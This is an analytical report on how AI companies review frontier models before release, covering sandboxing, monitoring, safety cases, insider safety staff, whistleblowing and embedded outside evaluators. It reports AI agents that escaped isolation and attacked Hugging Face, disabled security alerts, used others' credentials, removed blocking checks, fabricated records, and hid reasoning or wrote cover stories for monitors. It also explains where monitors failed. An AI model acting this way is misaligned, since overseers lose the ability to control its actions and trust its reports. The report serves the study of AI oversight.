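OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, though each company could still weaken its safeguards in response to the other while staying slightly safer.

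OpenAI publishes its findings mainly in system cards, which accompany major releases. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports on the models it has at the time, so it can discuss internal risks without waiting for a launch.

### The rules in force

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new version does not appear to have been published yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses the same categories against the High and Critical thresholds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card rates both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical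 in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High in self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released at that level.

The 2025 framework is weakest for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to stop developing them further until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But it gives examples only for the High standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity before any such update appeared.

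Two days before the release, OpenAI announced Astra's rating and, in the same post, discussed the safeguards that critical capabilities require. This arguably satisfied the rule, which doesn't require the company to specify the standard in any particular place. But OpenAI was therefore defining an adequate safeguard for Critical models while deciding whether to release the first one. Companies write thresholds and rules in advance partly to avoid making such choices under the pressure of a launch.

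### Reviews at three stages

The newest account of the procedure is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, 2026. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, with the board's committee overseeing them. The word "may" leaves it unclear how many of these reviews reach the group.

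OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: alignment training, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring that lets staff investigate and intervene. How much it relies on each layer changes as the model nears public release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the isolation |
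| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model, including replays of past coding work |
| External deployment | Customers' tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Wider safety tests, automated attacks, a look back at internal alerts and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

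OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage. The models have not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Researchers also use larger set-ups than ordinary customers do, such as the 10,000 agents they put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts what each model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

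A central system called the Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The servers store permissions briefly before rechecking them, which causes a delay that OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero. The models also stop if the Control Room itself fails.

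Internal deployment is the biggest jump in access. An employee might use the new model in OpenAI's internal version of ChatGPT, where it can read internal messages and change code that the company depends on. Monitoring at this stage focuses on attempts to take data out of the company or send secrets to unauthorised recipients. OpenAI also expects staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on a tool that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user.

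### From thresholds to safety cases

A threshold marks the point at which reviewers should worry. Under a threshold rule, a model with no alarming results goes ahead, even if the tests missed a danger. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It requires the developer to give positive reasons for confidence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the definition of reckless deployment does.

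Suppose a company claims that a training run will harm nobody outside the company. That might depend on two other claims, that the model cannot leave its sandbox and that staff will stop it before it does damage if it does leave. Evidence for the first could come from attempts to break the sandbox, and evidence for the second from timed alarm drills. A reviewer can then look for the weaker claim and challenge it. If the alarm takes 20 minutes and a capable model could steal a password in two, the second claim fails, even if the average results look good.

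OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that makes it hard to write them as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

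The guidelines that came with it are more concrete, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. If graders see it, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and staff would learn less by reading it. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, track how often models recognise a test, and decide how high that rate can go before it blocks further progress.

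These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Decisions about internal and external deployment still rest on the reviews and Safeguards Reports, which resemble safety cases but have no agreed standard of proof. A safety case also cannot cover a danger its writers never thought of. A safety case written before July 2026 for the evaluation that ended in the Hugging Face attack would presumably have relied on the isolation that failed.

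### An invented model from first test to release

Suppose a company that follows OpenAI's rules is training a model called Kestrel. Evaluators run 100 simulated attacks on computer networks, and the company has decided in advance that 50 successes would indicate High capability. Kestrel succeeds in 62. The company must now protect the model's weights better and start preparing safeguards, but reaching the High threshold doesn't by itself oblige it to stop training. Researchers could still pause the run, and would have good reason to if Kestrel had also tried to leave its sandbox.

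The Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report and notices that some of the simulations resemble published exercises, which might have inflated the score. It asks for a deep dive, for which outside experts build five reasonably well-protected networks. Kestrel breaks into three without help, and the group rates it High. If the group had dismissed the first score, Kestrel would have gone ahead without the High safeguards, and every later review would have started from the wrong rating.

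The company's engineers now want Kestrel for everyday coding. Large-scale internal use of a High cyber model requires safeguards against misalignment, so evaluators replay 10,000 old coding sessions with the new model. In 20 of them, or 0.2%, Kestrel gets around an explicit restriction. If staff run 200,000 sessions a week, the company should expect about 400 such cases. A monitor that catches 95% would miss about 20 of them a week, so the reviewers keep Kestrel in isolation.

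After more training the rate falls to 0.02%, which leaves about two unnoticed cases a week. Two skipped formatting checks would hardly matter, but two stolen passwords could be enough for the model to escape. The reviewers conclude from the replays that the remaining cases are minor, and let employees use the model.

For the public release, hired attackers try to trick Kestrel into helping with break-ins and succeed in three of 200 attempts. The advisory group finds this too risky for general release. It recommends giving Kestrel to vetted security experts for two months while engineers improve the classifiers.

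The chief executive can accept this advice, delay the model altogether, or release it to everyone and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. The board can reverse the decision, but every employee who could have held Kestrel back ultimately works for the chief executive. If Kestrel runs on the company's own servers, engineers can cut off access quickly, but users will still know about any software flaws they found with it.

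Real reviews can be shorter than this one. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before release and delivered its final report four days before release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its preliminary findings, delivered after four days, led to a change in the model.

### What insiders can see

Supporters of internal review argue that employees can observe a model in ways that outsiders can't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff track signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning, and use them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. They also watch agents working on real tasks. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. Someone who only questions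 the finished model is unlikely to discover such a misunderstanding.

Insiders can also act quickly and devote large resources to tests. No outside body could halt a model in 35 seconds by issuing an order. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and the agents adjust each attempt based on the last. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

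But staff with full access can still misjudge a model. OpenAI's staff had the access and tools to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that they weren't monitoring it because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

SecureBio's review shows that outsiders can also find problems. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along, so customers were probably never exposed, but one layer of protection, the model's own refusals, had almost disappeared. Only employees could retrain or reconfigure the model, so the repair depended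 on them.

A company can also share its access. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations use some of the internal resources available to its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Whether careful operation makes the risk small

The case for careful operation is largely that several layers of safeguards can be reliable together even if no single layer is very good. If each of four layers missed one dangerous act in ten, and their failures were independent, only one dangerous act in 10,000 would get past all of them.

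An incident on September 20 gives this some support. An agent in training used a misconfigured name-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot, 日本時事新聞 reports. The isolation had failed, but the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI later added two independent barriers against the same method.

However, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. A month earlier it had set a faster standard, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied here, the staff broke it. OpenAI has since set up its detection of internet access to stop the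 work automatically, which should remove most of the delay.

A deeper objection is that the layers' failures are rarely independent. In the July attack, the agents used one internal service for software packages to get around two kinds of isolation. They exchanged messages by writing files to it, although OpenAI had meant to separate them, and they reached the internet through it. They also combined several other weaknesses, including unknown vulnerabilities and credentials that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). If a shared weakness lets 1% of dangerous acts past all four layers at once, the true failure rate in the example above is about one in 100, a hundred times the calculated figure.

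California's attorney general has gone further. According to ITPro, the state's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the incidents were single unauthorised acts and how many were worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credited OpenAI with admitting that its new model had reached High in self-improvement, but didn't expect the company's precautions to be enough when it mattered most.

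Careful operation also takes money and time. Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and that stricter security has delayed frontier research considerably. OpenAI's willingness to accept this is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. But managers could save money and time by deciding that a model needs less monitoring or security.

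### Evidence from gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that it learns about safety by releasing systems in stages. The idea is to give a few users access to a model, find its faults while they are still small, fix them and then give more people access. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) credited practical experience with "iterative deployment" for improvements in its safety infrastructure.

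The statistical argument for early deployment is strong. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A laboratory test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, testers need about 300,000 tasks as varied as those of real users, which early deployment supplies.

Real use also shows how far tests mislead. OpenAI studied models that often engaged in "metagaming", reasoning about the test itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This was surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects that someone is checking. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help to rank models. But the tests gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour, and OpenAI needed data from real use to discover this.

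Staff can then use what they find to improve safeguards without waiting for an outside customer to encounter the problem. After a model had taken misaligned actions during internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity.

The main objection to gradual release is that it works only for faults that appear early and do limited damage. A model that behaves well with little access may behave differently with more. If it were hiding its aims until it had a good opportunity to act on them, months of use without problems would be falsely reassuring. And if the first serious failure were irreversible, the developer would have no chance to fix the fault in a later version.

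Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. OpenAI accepts that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may be insufficient for the next. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so it had 75 days to learn from the first model before the second replaced it. A fault that takes three months of ordinary use to show up would have appeared after the replacement.

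These objections apply less to internal deployment and small trials than to a quick move to millions of users. A company also learns more from a trial if it decides beforehand what would make it stop the trial. Without such a rule, staff can treat each fault as one more thing to fix after the next expansion.

### The cost of holding a model back

A review can also do harm by stopping a useful model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", in which advanced AI gives people who protect computers a temporary advantage over attackers. In a small example reported by Help Net Security, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's ChatGPT Work found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and took another hour to address them. If hospitals and power companies could do the same, a long delay would leave them with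 flaws they might have fixed.

Help Net Security also reports OpenAI's claim that other companies had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the frontier. Suppose the gap is four months and a software company needs three months to find and repair its worst flaws. If OpenAI gives the company its model after one month, the company finishes just as attackers get a comparable open-weight model. If OpenAI waits three months, the company has only one month to work before attackers get one.

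This is a good argument for getting the model to defenders quickly, but not for giving it to everybody, since attackers would then have it on the same day. OpenAI's Daybreak programme reflects this by offering stronger cyber capabilities to security experts the company has vetted. However, vetting takes time and favours large, well-known organisations, while much of the world's software depends on volunteers and small firms.

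The argument also applies only to misuse. If the fear is that the model itself will act against its users' wishes, a rival's similar model is no reason to release another, and giving the model to a hospital puts it inside the hospital's network. Defenders need a capable model they can trust, so the alignment tests matter to them as much as to anyone.

Delay also hurts the company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that pausing work on the company's most capable models in September came at "a real competitive cost". That loss is different from the loss to a patient who waits longer for a treatment or a firm that stays open to attack. Reviewers who add the two together will tend to overstate the public's interest in a quick release, because the company can measure its own lost revenue far more easily than the harm it might cause.

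## What safety staff can do when management is in a hurry

A release review protects people only if a company's leaders wait for it and act on it. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered what careful employees could achieve if the leaders won't do so. He imagined an AI company that says it cares about the risks but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, except for ten employees who do. He thought those ten could make the company a good deal less dangerous if they chose their measures well.

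### Ten people with little money or goodwill

Shlegeris described a company careful enough to rely on safety cases. It would want less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tried hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will meet this standard, and he worries that safety researchers plan too much for a responsible company with a comfortable lead.

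At the company Shlegeris imagines, as at many start-ups, staff who want to do something can often just do it. But the ten safety staff have little influence, and they keep their jobs only while the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris imagines a budget of about 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also require very little work from other employees, because managers will drop any rule that slows their teams down. Anything those employees have to deal with must be simple, though the ten can build complicated tools for their own use.

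Safety staff can check what the company's coding agents do by reading the agents' logs afterwards, so that nobody has to wait. If they insist on approving every risky action beforehand, an engineer with a deadline will soon complain, and the safety staff will probably lose the argument. By reading logs, they will discover some problems too late to prevent them, but managers who see one alarming log may accept a stricter rule that they would have rejected at first.

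The ten have only 3% of the company's computing power for monitoring, which limits how much they can check. If monitoring a system takes 20% as much computing power as the system itself, as OpenAI's new monitoring does, they could cover systems that use 15% of the company's computing power. They would have to pick the most dangerous ones.

In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, because large software systems are so complicated that nearly any change creates trouble for somebody. He also thought 3% was too generous. Ten people among 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff, and managers who care little about their subject would give them less than their share, perhaps 0.3%. That would be enough to monitor only 1.5% of the company's computing. But Shah agreed that a team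 could do useful safety work with 0.3%, and he thought it could probably monitor internal use after the fact. He was more doubtful about who the ten would be, since ten safety researchers picked at random might not accomplish much. A defender of the plan conceded that some of them would need political skills that are uncommon in the field.

A company could also shut the ten out without firing them. It could keep information within each department or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. If AI systems take over most of the research, a few trusted people could run the most advanced project in secret. This becomes easier as automation advances, so employees may have more influence now than they will in two years.

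Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside a reckless company than inside it, and wants those outside to develop safety methods that the ten inside could adopt with few resources. He suggests that if the reckless company is well ahead, safety staff at more responsible rivals might do more good by producing research it can use than by securing their own weaker models.

### Evidence, refusal and the law

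Presenting evidence is usually the least confrontational way for staff to change a decision. An executive who has heard many theoretical warnings may still react to a log in which the company's own agent steals a password. Evidence works on leaders who are undecided or badly informed, but leaders who don't want to know can forbid the research or stop staff from publishing it.

An employee can also refuse to sign off on a model. At OpenAI this can't stop a launch, because the chief executive can decide without the advisory group. But a refusal forces a manager to overrule an expert openly, and it may leave a document that a board member or a court could read later. Many managers would rather allow another week of testing than do this. Refusing becomes less effective the more often someone does it, since colleagues will soon stop consulting a person who always refuses.

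If managers ignore a warning, some staff can turn to the authorities. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or managers with the power to deal with it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter.

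SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee who sees managers skip a step the framework requires could therefore report a breach of the law. But if the framework allows the chief executive to accept a risk, an employee who thinks the risk is too high may have no breach to report.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude those who train the models. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees if they report a suspected breach of the law. In the European Union, the directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, and it offers little to someone who complains that the whole industry is moving too fast.

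### The employees' letter

Employees who think management is rushing a release can write an open letter. Each of them may worry privately without knowing how many colleagues feel the same, and they can find out from the list of signatures. Google and OpenAI employees have used an open letter to urge limits on military uses of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they argued that attempts to divide the companies work only if "none of us know where the others stand".

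On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Their reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

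akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from that day, counts 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. By the next day the total was 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It included Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early count quoted there put the share of staff who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

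Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI agreed that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' support made the letter more influential, but signing it was hardly a protest. Employees take little risk in signing what their chief executive has signed, so the signatures don't show how many would defy their managers. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names. The letter asked a government to act, so no company had to change its own plans.

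Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the political climate in mind, since the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused them of understating the danger. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean that models sometimes break out of their sandboxes, or that they might wipe out humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

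Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody would leave on their own. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted preparations for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, wrote only that he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary and that failing to plan for one would be negligent. The letter is good evidence that people at the top of these companies fear automated AI research, but its signatories could still disagree about almost every practical step.

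### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He said on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he first meant only to leave, then decided that the resignation itself could be useful.

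Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety. He had spent three years helping to make models more capable at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the last four months were at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could not be accused of promoting them, although NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that he still held OpenAI stock.

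He feared that pressure to win would later lead staff to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He accused neither company of hiding a particular danger, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His resignation is therefore useful evidence of what people inside the companies believe and where they think the race is heading, but weak evidence that either company had already deployed a model recklessly.

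Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right about Anthropic, better evidence of danger will not by itself change the company's course, because its leaders already accept much of the evidence and draw a different conclusion from it.

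Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, though he said current models posed no such threat. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He kept his job after saying this, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of open disagreement. According to IBTimes Australia, neither company published a detailed rebuttal.

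Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon's concerns when he promised a bill to pause AI development. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay with his own call to pace frontier AI development. But Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, so he might well have written the essay even if Coxon had stayed.

Most people who leave over safety do so more quietly. Shlegeris wrote that most of the many he had talked to had not criticised their companies directly afterwards. They had mainly found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another participant in the same discussion counted about six people who had publicly called OpenAI reckless as they left. The effect of a resignation also depends on who leaves. Anthropic lost a researcher who was making its models more powerful. If the ten people in Shlegeris's example resigned, their company would lose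 the only staff reading its agents' logs.

### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, 2026, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the danger, and staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

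An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might delay its work or withhold a model even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed the description of the models in its reply. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report includes no response from executives to the charge about profits.

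Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how many of them work at the companies, or whether they ran the tests or only heard about them. LinkedIn totals from July imply that Anthropic and OpenAI have about 16,000 employees between them. Two dozen people would be 0.15% of that, so the claim about "many employees" depends on the sources' impressions of their colleagues. Alarmed employees are also more likely to call a reporter than contented ones. Without failure rates, "difficult to contain" could mean that a model often probes its sandbox or that it regularly gets out.

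Still, there are good reasons to take the report seriously. Staff who talk to the press risk their jobs, so anonymity alone doesn't suggest they are exaggerating. Hubinger had made similar points under his own name, and OpenAI had disclosed that its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had already quoted a source on "a lot of real concern internally" in August. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Public testimony would let people question them about what they had seen.

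The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, so a company should hold each model back until its safeguards work and then release it. Engineers have repaired many faults this way, and a company that releases nothing can't easily pay for the repairs. But one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Staff would then struggle to tell a fixed model from one that had learned to hide the fault.

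Others would keep the most capable models inside the companies. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version in which outsiders get limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would keep the full model away from criminals, and the company could still earn money from it. It would do much less to stop a model from acting against its own developer, because the model would already have access to the company's systems during internal use. It would also leave a few companies with sole use of the most powerful AI, and fewer outsiders could notice its faults.

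A third group wanted to stop training new models. Coxon had similarly suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Only this position doesn't require anyone to contain the next model. The usual objection is that if one company stops alone, its rivals will take the lead, and they may be less careful. Another is that safety researchers need capable models to help them. However, one commentator quoted by thezvi saw that help as a reason for delay. He used to think a short delay was pointless, but he said agents had sped up the best alignment researchers so much that an extra six months might now decide the outcome.

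The choice depends largely on whether staff can reliably test a model that may be smarter than they are. Staff who think this is possible should want more time and better tests, and a small team can contribute to both. If they think it's impossible, they need management or a government to stop the training, and ten people with 3% of the computing power can't bring that about by working quietly.

### Whether careful people should work there

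People who advise taking these jobs argue that if a worried researcher declines, the company may hire someone who worries less or leave the post empty. Employees see models months before the public does, can fix faults themselves, and are more credible when they speak out. Coxon's warning drew so much attention partly because he had trained the models he was warning about.

This argument is strongest at companies with few careful people. Shlegeris usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, though his advice depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where many people would try to introduce reasonable safety measures anyway, so one more makes less difference.

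Critics answer that safety staff can make a reckless company look responsible. Customers, regulators and new recruits may trust it more because respected people work there. Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and a safety team reduces this to 8%. If the team's reputation lets the company release two models in the time it would have taken to release one, the chance of at least one accident rises to about 15%. With these invented numbers, the team does more harm than good if it leads the company to release over 26% more models. A defender would reply that competition sets the pace of releases and that the company would release just as many models without the team, but nobody has measured which is true.

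Safety work can also speed up development more directly. A method that makes an agent follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell. One participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's post recommended safety measures that improve the product, since a hurried company would welcome them. The measures a small team can most easily get adopted may therefore be the ones that help the company go faster. Someone who trains more capable models to gain influence over safety speeds up development from the first day and may never gain that influence.

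Safety staff may also lose the argument every time. The same discussion raised the possibility that people who quit had learned from the inside that their efforts would fail, in which case urging others to replace them would be bad advice. But what they learned may apply only to one company and one set of managers.

Money makes it harder for safety staff to leave. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that Anthropic asks applicants about putting its mission ahead of the future share price, and that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so an employee who warns that its models are out of control may reduce the value of their savings. Before starting such a job, a person could write down what would make them refuse a task, report a problem or resign, and show the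 list to a friend outside the company who owns no shares in it.

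## Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

Because the evidence stays inside the company, an employee can seldom prove to the public that a model is dangerous, and the company has much the same difficulty proving that it is safe. Many people therefore think a release review deserves trust only if outsiders can check it. Anthropic's chief executive more or less agrees. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

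Outsiders have tested frontier models for years, but usually just before release and for a few weeks at most. They learn what the finished model does in their tests, but not whether its training rewarded cheating, what it did while employees were using it, or whether managers skipped a step in the company's safety framework. An embedded evaluator could look into all of this. This is an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's models, systems and staff, like that of an employee.

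### What embedded evaluators would do

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company should admit a team of outside evaluators. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as completed models. He considers this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, since companies will not hold back for long if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same.

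Access to training matters because tests of a finished model can be misleading. If a model has learned in training to recognise tests and behave well in them, someone who tests only the finished model will see good behaviour. An evaluator who can compare earlier versions and read records of the model's everyday work may notice that its behaviour improved only in tests.

Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors in a bank alongside its employees. But these supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers, while an evaluator invited in by an AI company has only the powers the company grants. The evaluator reports to the company and, as far as their agreement allows, to the public.

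### The agreements since September

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the idea, and the company announced the terms on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

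Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic seems to have compromised somewhat to reach these terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

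Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The consultancy Accenture was the first company Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. But CNA describes every partnership except METR's as at an early stage.

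OpenAI had tried something similar before Amodei's essay. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept its devices on the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, but could not say what OpenAI had redacted.

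On September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on November 16 are narrower than that pledge. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

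Apollo's contract with OpenAI sets out what Apollo will test and what it can publish. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that determined testers can't provoke models into it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. A safety case could be built on these claims. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

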